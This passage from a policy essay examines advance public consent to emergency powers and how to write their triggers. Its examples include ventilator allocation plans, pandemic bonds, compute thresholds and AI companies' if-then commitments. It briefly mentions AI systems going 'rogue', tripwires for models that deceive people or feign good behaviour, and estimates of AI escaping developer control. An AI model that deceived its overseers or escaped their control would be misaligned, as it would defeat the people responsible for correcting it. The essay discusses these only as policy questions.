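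Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the Act was enough. She combined its nine verbs with its eleven kinds of transaction to get 99 powers, and found that none of the 98 besides the disputed one raises revenue. Jackson also argued from the Act's purpose, noting that congressional committee reports on the 1977 Act and on the 1941 law from which it took its wording described a power to control or freeze foreign-owned property.

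Gorsuch and Barrett disagreed about why judges should expect clear words. To show that common sense and context limit an instruction, Barrett described a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the kids have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days. Gorsuch replied that the trip plainly was fun, and that it might have been fine if the children's other parent had taken them. In his view, the babysitter went too far because she was using someone else's authority, and an agent needs clear permission to do anything extraordinary. He cited an 1841 English case in which a mine manager had borrowed money on the owners' credit. The court held that the manager needed express authority to do so, even in a sudden emergency.

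Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports, and that Congress knew this in 1977 when it reused the wording of an older law. In 1975, an appeals court had upheld President Nixon's 1971 tariff of 10 percent on most imports under that older law. Kavanaugh also found it odd that a president could block all imports from China but could not charge a one-dollar tariff on them. He would not apply the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs, because Congress usually wants presidents to have flexibility there.

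The majority answered that one lower-court ruling about a limited tariff that lasted less than five months could not settle what the words meant. It also quoted a House committee's 1977 complaint that presidents had turned the older law into "something quite different from what was envisioned in 1917". The one-dollar tariff is a good objection if the only concern is how severely a measure restricts trade, but it is weaker if the concern is control of public money, because a tariff lets a president raise money without a new vote in Congress, while an import ban raises none.

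The dispute was about which tools the president could use, and the Court did not decide whether drug trafficking and trade deficits were real emergencies. This suggests a partial answer to the government's complaint. Legislators can list the actions they are willing to allow even if they cannot list every future threat. Gorsuch noted that the phrase "tax on imported goods" would have been clear enough. The AI law could likewise allow or forbid the deletion of copies that people obtained lawfully, without anyone predicting which model would be involved. Listing actions does not solve the flood case, in which the law plainly names evacuation and only the consequences are new.

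If the university challenged the secretary's order, judges might well call it extraordinary, since it would delete software that thousands of organizations use. But the developer is foreign, and Roberts left open how the doctrine applies to foreign affairs outside tariffs. Timing would also be a problem. The tariff ruling came about a year after the first tariffs and affected more than $130 billion that the government had collected, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Within hours, the administration had imposed replacement tariffs under the law with the 15 percent cap. A government can refund tariffs a year late, but a late ruling could not undo infections spread by an evacuation.

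### Agreeing on who decides

The public might not need to foresee every case if it agreed on who should decide the cases it missed. Economists have studied this idea in contracts. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but the contract cannot list every possible impurity, and ten years later the one that matters turns out to be ash. The mine may be entitled to supply ashy coal, and it can charge a high price for cleaner coal because bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive.

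For Oliver Hart, the important question is who has the right to decide whatever the contract left out. He calls this the residual control right, and it belongs to whoever owns the asset, here the mine. A plant that fears being exploited can buy the mine in advance, but the mine's manager will then have less reason to look for improvements. Bolton, in *Covenant of Good Faith & The Economics of Contracts*, adds that because thinking through even foreseeable matters takes time, people may sensibly leave them for later and may give one side the right to settle them.

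Some contracts transfer control when circumstances change. Oliver Hart cites research on venture capital deals in which the investor can gain control of a company's board if earnings fall below a set level. The clause does not specify what the investor must then do. It works much like the trigger in an advance authorization.

The AI law could likewise set up a panel to decide within 24 hours whether the secretary's powers extend to a case that the text does not clearly cover. If the panel approved the order against the downloadable model, the university could still think the decision wrong, but it could not say that the public had never considered who should make it. The panel would also know the facts of the case, which would address H. L. A. Hart's fear that fixed definitions settle cases before anyone knows what they involve.

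But somebody still has to decide which questions belong to the panel. Suppose the secretary asks it to approve a ban on imported computer chips because people are using them to run the foreign model. The panel must then decide whether a law about deleting models extends to chips, which means considering the law's words and purpose again. The panel may also change in ways nobody foresaw. Voters who expected independent engineers did not clearly agree to a panel of the secretary's former staff. And a university cannot opt out of the law, whereas the power plant could have refused the contract or bought the mine. If a case falls outside the panel's remit, the secretary must either wait for the legislature or take emergency action without authority.

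Consent to a procedure therefore leaves open which unforeseen cases the procedure covers, but it can still help. People who could never agree in advance about every possible model may be able to agree on who should decide, and a dispute about the panel's remit is smaller than a dispute about everything the secretary might do. This advantage depends on the remit being narrow, because if the law let the panel approve any measure it considered necessary, the earlier vote would show whom the public had trusted to decide but very little about what it had agreed to.

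## Getting real public consent to hypothetical decisions

An official who relies on the public's consent to a rule assumes that people thought about the cases it names before they agreed. That assumption is doubtful for emergencies. If a pollster asks a resident in a dry August whether the mayor may evacuate her street, the resident has little reason to imagine the night it happens, and saying yes requires nothing of her.

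Pandemic planners in Maryland and New York expected a severe influenza pandemic to leave hospitals with too few ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients whose lungs are failing. They asked members of the public in advance who should get one in a shortage. Hospitals had to consider the same question a few years later, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### The Maryland forums

Between May 2012 and May 2014, a team led from Johns Hopkins held 15 half-day forums across Maryland, eight for lay people and seven for health and disaster workers. In *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters*, Biddison, Gwon and colleagues (2018) describe the method and the views of the 324 participants.

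Participants received a background paper and then met in groups of five to nine, each with a trained facilitator, to discuss six principles for choosing among patients. Hospitals could favour those most likely to survive the illness, those likely to live longest afterwards, those who had lived through fewer stages of life, or those of special value to others in a pandemic. They could also serve whoever came first, or hold a lottery. Each group then considered whether a doctor may ever move a ventilator from one patient to another when both would die without it. A panel of experts answered factual questions but kept their own values out of the discussion. Participants filled in a survey before and after.

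By the end, 71 percent thought hospitals should often or always favour patients likely to survive the current illness, and 56 percent thought they should often or always favour patients with more expected years of life. Only 4 percent thought they should often or always use a lottery. Sixty-three percent thought taking a ventilator away could be right in some situations, 22 percent did not and 15 percent were unsure. Of the roughly 245 people who answered the ventilator question both times, 122 changed their minds during the day, so a poll that morning would have recorded many opinions that did not last until the afternoon.

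The notes also show that lay participants first tried to avoid the dilemma by looking for a technical solution ("Can't they build more ventilators?"). An opinion survey would probably have ended before they faced it.

The forums are less convincing as a measure of what Marylanders wanted. The team recruited through advertisements, flyers and community networks because it could not afford a random sample. Among lay participants, 63 percent had a college degree, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than five to one. The mix mattered because Black participants' odds of wanting hospitals to use expected years of life often or always were about a third of white participants' odds. Place may matter too, since *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation* (Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues, 2020) used the same method in Central Texas and found that people there more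 readily treated family as a central consideration.

*Getting Real* (Elson, Gwon and colleagues, 2021) describes how the plan the team finished in August 2017 departed from the forums. The drafters left out value to others, although 48 percent of participants had wanted hospitals to use it often or always, because most bioethicists oppose giving frontline workers priority in this way. They also narrowed the principle of expected life-years so that it only lowered the priority of patients with less than a year to live. Participants had worried that a broader measure would penalize people whose lives were shorter because of racism and poor health care. Both changes are defensible, but the last forum took place three years before the plan was finished, so participants had agreed to some principles but never to the plan itself.

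### New York's guidelines

A New York state bioethics panel released draft rules in 2007 for allocating ventilators to adults in an influenza pandemic, then invited written comments and held 13 focus groups around the state in 2011. Han and Koch (2020), who worked on the final version, explain in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* that the panel thought the public would accept the rules only if they reflected New Yorkers' values.

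The final version, the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), is designed to save the most lives. Hospitals first exclude patients who will almost certainly die soon even with aggressive treatment. They then rank the rest with the SOFA score, which adds up points for failure in six organs and systems, including the lungs, liver and kidneys. After 48 hours and again after 120 hours, a triage officer or committee that never meets the patient checks whether the score has improved enough. If not, the patient may lose the ventilator to someone else.

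The Task Force estimated that 89,610 influenza patients would need ventilators in a severe six-week outbreak. The state had 8,991, and hospitals normally used 85 percent of theirs. The Task Force nevertheless made the guidelines voluntary, because nobody had tested them in a real emergency and a fixed regulation could not keep up with new clinical evidence. It recommended a law to protect doctors from lawsuits if they followed the guidelines.

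### What happened to both plans in 2020

Maryland's governor declared a catastrophic health emergency on March 5, 2020. He probably had the legal power to impose rules for allocating ventilators, as the Maryland Attorney General had concluded in a 2015 opinion. But the state had never endorsed the 2017 plan, and Ropes & Gray's *Key Considerations for COVID-19 Emergency Triage Policies in Maryland* (2020) notes that no allocation order followed the declaration.

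Five hospital systems turned the plan, which had begun with public forums, into working instructions and sent drafts to the governor's office. According to Elson and colleagues, the governor put the instructions on hold until the situation required them. The hospitals asked an ethics group that had seen a draft not to share it because they feared that different versions would circulate. Many other hospitals could not get the instructions. At a small hospital on the Eastern Shore, the director of chaplaincy searched at length for any guidance on what to do if supplies ran out.

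New York Governor Andrew Cuomo told a reporter at the end of March, "There's no protocol." Michigan Public's *Ventilator Shortages Loom As States Ponder Rules For Rationing* (2020) pointed out that New York had published one five years earlier. The president of the state medical society said that some emergency physicians were being told, in effect, to use their own judgment. Gotham Gazette's *As They Issue Dire Shortage Warnings, Neither State Nor City Has Plan* quotes a health department spokesperson as saying that the guidelines were not binding policy, though staff had been reading them. Ellis Hospital adopted the guidelines openly in April, but according to the bioethicist Martin Strosberg, other hospitals refused to reveal their methods.

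Both governors concentrated on finding more machines and beds, much as the forum participants had wanted to. They largely succeeded. Maryland never had to ration ventilators, and researchers know of one case of rationing in New York City that spring. But for weeks, neither doctors nor residents knew what rule doctors would have to apply. Public deliberation had prepared some citizens for the decision, but it had not committed any official to use the result.

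New York's caution about untested rules later looked wise. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applied the guidelines to the records of 674 patients who had been on ventilators in one hospital system during the spring surge, and whose outcomes were known. The researchers ran the simulation 10,000 times because the guidelines break ties by lottery. On average, 164 patients would have lost or been refused a ventilator over 15 days. About 44 percent of them had survived, compared with about 35 percent of the new patients who would have received the reassigned machines. Following the guidelines would have saved about 53 patients but lost about 73 who had survived.

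The difference in survival rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.06), and many records lacked part of the SOFA score, so the simulation does not prove that the guidelines would have caused more deaths. Still, it exposes a weakness in this kind of consent, because New Yorkers who supported saving the most lives also had to trust the planners' prediction that the scoring system would do so.

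### Imagined choices and real ones

Even people who attend closely to a scenario may misjudge what they would accept if it happened. One form of this error is what economists call hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. In a typical study, some people state what they would give to protect a stretch of river, and others make the same choice with their own money. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which pools 462 observations from 87 valuation studies, finds that people overstate their willingness to pay by a factor of two. Schmidt and Bijmolt's *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* finds a smaller average gap of 21 percent, which grows with the value of the product.

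These studies give a reason to expect people to agree too easily to burdens they do not yet face. But a legislature cannot use the figures to work out how much to discount support for an evacuation law, because someone who buys a product usually knows what it is, while a resident who has never left home for a flood has to imagine both the danger and the inconvenience. Researchers sometimes try to reduce the bias by warning people about it before they answer, and a forum could do the same.

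Living wills are a closer comparison, because a person states in advance which treatments she would want if she became too ill to decide, so that others can act on her consent later. Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued in *Enough: The Failure of the Living Will* (2004) that living wills fail at every stage. Most Americans had not written one. Those who had often did not know what they would want in an illness they had never had, or could not turn their wishes into instructions a doctor could use. Fagerlin and Schneider cited evidence that almost a third of preferences about life-sustaining treatment changed over periods as short as two years.

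A document may also fail to help the people who must interpret it. Peter Ditto and colleagues published a randomized trial in 2001 in which 401 outpatients aged 65 or older each chose a relative or friend to decide for them. Some surrogates tried to predict the patient's wishes unaided. Others first read the patient's written directive, and some of those also discussed it with the patient. Neither the document nor the discussion made the predictions significantly more accurate.

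Ditto's group later interviewed older people before a hospital stay, soon after it, and again months later. In *Context Changes Choices* (2006), they reported that people wanted less life-sustaining treatment just after leaving hospital, but later returned to roughly their original wishes. This complicates the idea that experience reveals what someone really wants, since the change in their wishes soon after the hospital stay did not last.

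Later evidence is less bleak than Fagerlin and Schneider's title suggests. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014), Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed 24 studies and found that most preferences stayed the same. Preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill patients and people who had done some advance planning. Planning may have helped people settle their views, or people with settled views may have been more willing to plan. Either way, a considered answer seems more reliable than a casual one, though it can still go out of date.

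The comparison with a living will is also limited. A living will concerns one person's body, and that person can revoke it, but a voter who changes her mind about the flood law remains subject to it until a majority agrees with her.

### What voters reward

Elections may not supply the missing attention, even though opponents of an emergency law can campaign against it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness with county-level results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of future damage.

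Sean Gailmard and John Patty challenged the conclusion that this makes voters short-sighted. In *Preventing Prevention* (2019), they built a mathematical model in which rational voters behave similarly. Voters can see that a flooded town needs help, but they often cannot tell whether spending on prevention answered a real danger or served a politician's own interests. The model offers another explanation for the pattern Healy and Malhotra found, but it is not evidence against the pattern itself.

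On either explanation, a flood law's survival through two elections is weaker evidence of consent than it seems. If voters rarely reward or punish politicians for preparing for disasters, voters' silence may mean only that nobody thought about the law. Politicians also have little electoral reason to explain a power that may never be used, so a drafter cannot count on a campaign to produce public debate about it.

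### What polls on AI risk can support

The same difficulty affects claims that the public wants the government to be able to stop dangerous AI. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a Politico poll from September 2026, taken after several incidents that summer in which AI systems went "rogue". Six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity", and half said development should be paused.

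The poll is good evidence of widespread worry, and a legislator could reasonably cite it as a reason to hold hearings, but it is poor evidence that the public consents to any particular power. "Someday" could mean next year or next century. A person who sees a moderate risk may still distrust the officials who would get the power to deal with it. Someone who wants development to pause may mean that companies should stop training larger models, and not expect the technology secretary to order a hospital to delete the one it already uses.

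A law has to settle who decides, which models it covers, how long an order lasts and who pays for the damage. Each of these choices can reduce support. Suppose half the public wants a pause, 60 percent of those people would let the secretary order one, and 60 percent of that group would accept it without compensation for businesses. Only 18 percent of the public would then support all three parts. Both 60 percent figures are invented, and real voters often accept a law even though they dislike some of it, but the poll cannot show whether they would accept this one.

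In the ventilator research, 69 percent of lay participants in Maryland wanted hospitals to favour likely survivors often or always, but only 58 percent thought a doctor should ever take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. In the New York simulation, about 94 percent of the patients who went without a ventilator had one taken away, while hospitals refused one to very few new arrivals. So taking ventilators away, the part of the policy that troubled people most, would have accounted for nearly all of its use.

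### Testing advance consent

A drafter can check whether people considered the power they were granting, even though she cannot make them experience an emergency in advance. She should first check what they were told about its drawbacks, including how many false alarms to expect for each real emergency. For the flood law, they should have been told about lost wages and closed shops on nights when the river stops rising at five metres. The Maryland team met part of this test by asking every group directly about taking a ventilator from a patient who needed it. A question about whether AI development should pause fails the test if respondents don't know what they would give up.

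The people who would bear those harms also need a hearing before the text is final. In Maryland, disability advocates met representatives of the five hospital systems only in 2020, after an ethics group arranged it. Civil rights advocates objected to the plan's use of age to break ties and to scores that might disadvantage disabled patients. The New York Civil Liberties Union (2020) called New York's guidelines discriminatory and supported a request for binding rules. Alabama's 2010 plan denied ventilators to patients with "profound mental retardation", and the state removed the rule only after a federal civil rights complaint in 2020. If planners had invited these objections earlier, they could have dealt with them before the pandemic. A hearing makes supporters answer the best case against the power, even though opponents do not get a veto.

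People also need a specific text to discuss. New York met this need better than Maryland, because its focus groups met after the draft had appeared. But people in Maryland could question the basic principles before experts had settled on them. A government could get both advantages by holding open forums first, then showing the draft to some of the same people and asking them who may give an order under it, what the order may require and when it ends. If most of the law's supporters could not answer, their approval would reflect trust in the government or fear of the danger more than agreement to the power. Elected representatives can still consent on their behalf, as they do to a complicated tax law, but only if they have debated the text themselves.

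Finally, the public has to be asked again from time to time. When COVID-19 arrived, Maryland's last forum was almost six years old and New York's focus groups were about nine years old. In November 2021, the Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network's *Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (2021) recommended a framework to the state, adapted from the earlier plan, but it relied on forums held before anyone had lived through the pandemic. A legislature could instead schedule a new debate every few years, informed by a record of each use and each false alarm. For the flood law, a good time would be several months after a needless evacuation, when residents would know how two days away from home had affected them and their initial anger would have passed.

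## Writing the trigger

The trigger in the flood law is a forecast that the river will pass six metres at the town bridge within 24 hours. The drafter had to make several choices, each of which affects how often the mayor will get her powers and how often she will use them needlessly.

### Harm done or danger expected

The drafter could have let the mayor act only once there was water in the streets. Anyone can verify harm that has already happened, so an official who wants more power cannot fake the trigger. Residents also obey more readily when they can see the reason for an order. But an evacuation order may then come too late, because leaving home through a metre of moving water can be more dangerous than staying upstairs.

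A trigger based on expected danger leaves time to act, but it relies on a forecast, which may be wrong or suit the person who asked for it. The forecast can also be hard to judge afterwards. After an evacuation, residents can check whether the river reached six metres. But if a health officer closes a market and no epidemic follows, the closure may have prevented one or been pointless.

Whether a trigger should use observed harm or a forecast depends largely on how the harm grows. The first cases of a disease do little damage compared with what may follow, so a law can treat them as a warning. A dam collapse does most of its harm at the start, so the law has to rely on a forecast. Drafters can sometimes compromise by using an early sign that people can observe, such as the water level at a gauge 50 kilometres upstream. They know from past floods which level matters, but they have no such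 record for a danger that has never occurred.

### Precise rules and general standards

"Six metres at the town bridge" is a rule, and "a serious risk of flooding" is a standard. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when the detail is supplied, with lawmakers supplying it in advance for a rule and an adjudicator supplying it for a standard after people have acted.

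Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules take more effort to write, because somebody has to work out the right answer before any case arises, while standards take more effort to use, because people have to work out what the words require each time. A rule therefore tends to be worth the effort for common events. Officials can study a road once and then apply the speed limit to millions of drivers. If an event may happen once in thirty years, or never, the advance research may be wasted.

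This seems to favour standards for emergency laws, such as the loosely worded Texas evacuation statutes, but the difficulty of working out an answer depends on when it has to be done. Engineers can spend a dry summer deciding that six metres is the dangerous height. If they have to decide what "serious" means while the river is rising, they use up hours the town needs to move people. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to behave as a law intends when they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. A shopkeeper who knows about the six-metre line can watch the forecast and move her stock.

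A common complaint about rules is that they cover both too much and too little. The river might flood the town at 5.8 metres in a strong wind, or stay behind a new levee at 6.2. Kaplow attributes this problem to how simple a law is, which is separate from whether its details are decided early or late. The legislature could write a more complicated rule, with one height for calm weather and another for high wind. But the hydrologist would then have more to check during an emergency, and an error in any of the conditions could stop the mayor from acting.

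### Published figures or an official's judgment

Some insurance policies remove judgment altogether by using a parametric trigger, which depends only on whether published figures cross set values. A hurricane policy might pay out when the wind at a weather station reaches a certain speed, without anyone inspecting the damage. Payment can be quick, and there is no assessor for either side to pressure.

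The figure may not reflect the harm, a danger insurers call basis risk. The storm might flatten a village but miss the weather station. In the river town, a blocked culvert could flood the mapped zone while the gauge at the bridge showed four metres. People may also change their behaviour to stay on whichever side of the threshold benefits them. Some figures may not exist, because places in crisis are often bad at collecting statistics.

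An official can notice the blocked culvert, but she can also hesitate or give in to a mayor who wants the powers, and disputes over her decision take time to resolve. The flood law mixes the two methods, since the legislature fixed the height but a hydrologist has to forecast it. A drafter could add a limited exception that lets the hydrologist declare a flood below six metres, provided she gives written reasons and the order lapses after 24 hours instead of 72. The town could then act when six metres is too high a threshold, without giving her the same discretion in every case.

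### Closed lists and catch-all clauses

Most emergency laws cover several dangers. Suppose the legislature extends the flood law to dam failures and chemical spills. If the list is closed, residents know which events they have agreed to let the mayor act on, and a judge can easily reject an order about anything else. But if a wildfire approaches the town, the mayor has no power to evacuate the streets in its path.

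A catch-all clause, such as "or any other event that threatens life", would cover the fire, but also a heatwave, a crime wave and perhaps a strike by ambulance drivers. With such a clause, a mayor has little reason to prove that a listed event has occurred, so the list no longer restrains her. The "unusual and extraordinary threat" in the 1977 act behind the tariff case is nearly a catch-all clause with no list. When there is a list, judges can narrow the clause by reading its general words in light of the specific ones beside them. They would probably accept a wildfire as similar to a flood and reject a strike, but the mayor cannot be sure of that when she gives the order.

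Drafters can reduce the problem in two ways. They can list broad kinds of event instead of particular ones. A health law that names a family of viruses, for example, also covers members that nobody has yet discovered. They can also attach weaker powers to the catch-all clause. A mayor might be able to evacuate people for 72 hours in a listed emergency but only for 12 hours in an unlisted one, which would give the council time to meet. Residents would then know that the powers they were approving for unforeseen events were limited.

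### How many false alarms to accept

However the drafter words the trigger, it will sometimes go off when there is no danger and sometimes fail to go off when there is. She can reduce one error by accepting more of the other, and the right balance depends on how much harm each error does.

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. If the mayor acts and there is no danger, the town loses *C*. If she waits and the danger is real, the town loses *L*, the damage that acting would have prevented, minus what acting would have cost. The expected loss from acting is (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the expected loss from waiting is *p* × *L*. Acting is better when

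*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a needless evacuation does 2 units of harm and a missed flood does 100, the threshold for evacuating is a flood probability of 2/102, or about 2 percent, so the mayor can send people away even when she thinks a flood is unlikely.

Now suppose that danger is present in 1 percent of months, and that an alarm sounds in 90 percent of the dangerous months and 5 percent of the safe ones. In 1,000 months, or about 83 years, the alarm sounds in 9 of the 10 dangerous months and about 50 of the 990 safe ones. Only 9 of the roughly 59 alarms, or about 15 percent, are real.

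About 85 percent of alarms will be false, but the chance of danger after an alarm is still far above 2 percent, so the mayor should act on every one. Without the alarm, the chance of danger in any month is 1 percent, which is too low to justify an evacuation. The total costs over the 1,000 months show why the alarm is worth having and why a stricter trigger might not be better. The last row assumes a stricter trigger that catches only 60 percent of dangers but sounds falsely in only 1 percent of safe months.

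| Policy over 1,000 months | Needless actions | Missed dangers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Act every month | 990 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Act on the alarm | 49.5 | 1 | 199 |
| Act on the stricter alarm | 9.9 | 4 | 420 |

About 38 percent of the stricter system's alarms are real, so residents would probably consider it more reliable. But it costs them more than twice as much because it misses three more floods.

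These results depend heavily on the inputs. With the first alarm, acting stops being worthwhile once the loss from a needless action exceeds about 18. An order that shut down a region's hospitals could easily cause a loss that large on the same scale. The frequency of danger matters too. If danger is present in one month in 1,000 instead of one in 100, fewer than 2 percent of alarms are real, and acting on them is no longer quite justified. The town can estimate the frequency of floods from its records, but estimates of how often an AI system will escape its developer's control could easily differ by a factor of ten. People who disagree about the frequency will disagree about the trigger even if they value everything else alike.

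The formula also adds up losses without regard to who bears them. Shopkeepers may pay for most of the false alarms, while the people the law protects live closer to the river. Compensation would make that fairer, but shopkeepers can count on it only if it is in the law before the first evacuation.

Under the first alarm, the mayor would order an evacuation about every 17 months, but a flood would follow only about once every nine years. After the third false alarm, residents who had agreed to the law without knowing this would have good reason to think it had failed. Some would then stay home during a real flood, reducing the benefit that justified acting on weak evidence. A legislature that wants a sensitive trigger therefore has to persuade the public to accept false alarms.

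### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility shows what can happen when drafters guard mainly against paying too readily. The World Bank launched it in 2017, after the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2014, to get money quickly to poor countries during large outbreaks. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) describes how the facility also moved some of the risk from governments' budgets to financial markets. Investors bought bonds that paid interest. If an outbreak met the conditions, they lost some or all of their money, which the facility sent to the affected countries.

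The insurance covered a list of virus families, with different conditions for each. For Ebola, it required at least 250 deaths, including at least 20 in a second country. An outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people. Only a few people died across the border in Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing.

The trigger had worked as written. The facility's designers wanted to insure against outbreaks that crossed borders, and they had chosen 20 deaths abroad as the sign of one. But responders contained the spread at the border partly through the kind of work the insurance was meant to fund, and their success helped prevent a payout. The facility did send grants to Congo from a separate cash fund, which its managers had more discretion to use.

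COVID-19 fit better because the list named coronaviruses as a family, which covered a virus nobody had identified when the bonds went on sale. According to Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, the payout still depended on seven conditions. These covered the outbreak's size, spread and growth, and the bonds could not pay out until 12 weeks after it began.

The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on January 30, 2020, and called the outbreak a pandemic on March 11. Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds* gives March 31 as the date the last conditions were met. AIR Worldwide, which calculated the figures, reported this on April 17 (World Bank, 2020). Ten days later, nearly seven weeks after the pandemic declaration, the facility divided the money among 64 countries.

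The poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases by the time the conditions were met, or 0.62 percent of the world's total, which implies a worldwide count of about 750,000. The low share may partly reflect how few tests those countries could run. A trigger that counts reported cases can respond most slowly in places with the weakest health systems, which need the money most.

The facility paid $195.84 million. Artemis, a news service on catastrophe bonds, reports that investors in the riskier class lost all of their $150 million. Investors in the safer class had put up $275 million, but their contracts limited the loss from a coronavirus to 16.67 percent, or about $46 million. The payout in the worst pandemic in a century was less than half of the $425 million in cover, and each country received about $3 million on average.

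According to the Bretton Woods Project, critics had long complained that the criteria made the facility slow and complicated. Meenan, a risk finance specialist, points out that the payout exceeded all the public money put into the facility. That is a fair defence of the purchase as an investment, but it does not answer the complaint about speed, since early money can help stop an outbreak before it spreads. *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, an opinion piece in Devex, argued for improving the facility instead of discarding it. The World Bank closed it on April 30, 2021.

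Each added condition rules out some payments that nobody intended, but it can also block a payment in a real pandemic. If each of seven conditions had a 95 percent chance of holding in a real pandemic, and the chances were independent, all seven would hold only about 70 percent of the time. The two sides also had different interests. A needless payment would have cost a poor country nothing, and its clinics could have used the money anyway. Investors would have borne the loss and would have demanded more interest for taking that risk. In the last section's calculation, *C* was high for investors and near zero for the countries.

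### If-then commitments

AI companies began writing triggers for themselves in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, described it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A company promises to put certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, and to delay the model if those protections are not ready. These promises restrain a company instead of empowering an official, but the companies writing them face the same problem of defining the condition.

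In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is a model that can guide a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A footnote gives a more exact version, in which the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and the chance of success might be above 10 percent. People who expect such a model soon can support the promise because it will bring protections quickly, while those who think it is decades away can support it because it will require little more of them than some tests.

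The ideal test would be to give novices a laboratory and the model, and see whether they could build the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use easier tasks, such as biology questions. If a model fails the easy tasks, it is unlikely to manage the hard one. Karnofsky also suggests a buffer, so that protections start when tests show a model is near the tripwire, before anyone can show that it has crossed it. Karnofsky (2024) returned to the choice of tripwires in a second article that December.

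The weakness of this method became clear when models started to pass the easy tests. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that capability levels set in advance had been "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the company could not show that the risk was high either, because a model that answers questions well may still be unable to help a novice in a laboratory. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

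Anthropic dealt with this in May 2025 by turning on its stricter protections without waiting for certainty, which was sensible because the protections were affordable. The decision did much less to persuade other companies or governments to act, since the evidence justified a precaution but was too weak to justify raising an alarm.

The expected consequences of crossing a threshold also affected how people judged the evidence. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who led the rewrite of the company's policy explains that the earlier version seemed to require a pause, possibly for years, if a model crossed one of the higher thresholds. The employee felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models had not crossed them, but does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. A legislature that attaches a drastic response to a vague trigger should expect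 similar pressure on whoever decides whether it has been met.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists tripwires that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive people or to feign good behaviour. It argues that AI systems have now crossed or nearly crossed them, and that companies should pause as if they had promised to. The post is a useful warning that people can get used to events they once considered alarming. But someone writing in 2020 might have chosen deception as a tripwire assuming that only a very powerful system would be capable of it. If weaker systems turn out to deceive people too, the tripwire was partly a mistake, and following it would preserve the mistake. The post's list does not show whether people now dismiss a tripwire because their standards have slipped or because they know more.

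### Compute thresholds

Governments have often preferred triggers based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can estimate this amount before training begins, so a government can act before the model exists. Engineers who disagree about whether a model is dangerous can still agree on how much computation went into it.

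But computation is only an indirect sign of what a model can do, and the relationship changes quickly. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the European threshold. Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run, for instance by letting it reason longer before it answers, and a count of training operations may miss that.

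A legislature could make the threshold fall by a factor of three every year. After five years, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ would be about 4 × 10²³, and it would cover many small developers and university laboratories. A falling threshold would be right if the purpose were to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. If the purpose were to watch the most advanced models of the day, the threshold would have to rise, because the leading developers keep using more computation. A fixed threshold serves neither purpose for long, and a drafter who has not decided between the two cannot know whether to raise or lower it.

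A computation threshold is more useful for deciding which developers must test their models than for deciding when officials may shut one down. If the threshold is too low, developers must test some harmless models. A shutdown could then depend on the test results, although this brings back the ambiguity that Anthropic described. The bills proposed in 2026 define the models they cover in several ways.

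### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases its threshold for AI-driven research on the speed of progress. A model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would meet the threshold. So would an AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress, whether the company observes it or only expects it.

Doubling the rate of progress is more demanding than it sounds, because it squares the yearly gain. If developers normally gain a factor of three from computation and a factor of three from better algorithms in a year, their models advance as if they had used nine times the computation. At twice that rate, they would make two such years of progress in one, equivalent to 9 × 9 = 81 times the computation. The threshold was also hard to word clearly. After readers found parts of the policy unclear, Anthropic (2026)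 published a clearer definition of the threshold in April, only weeks after the policy appeared.

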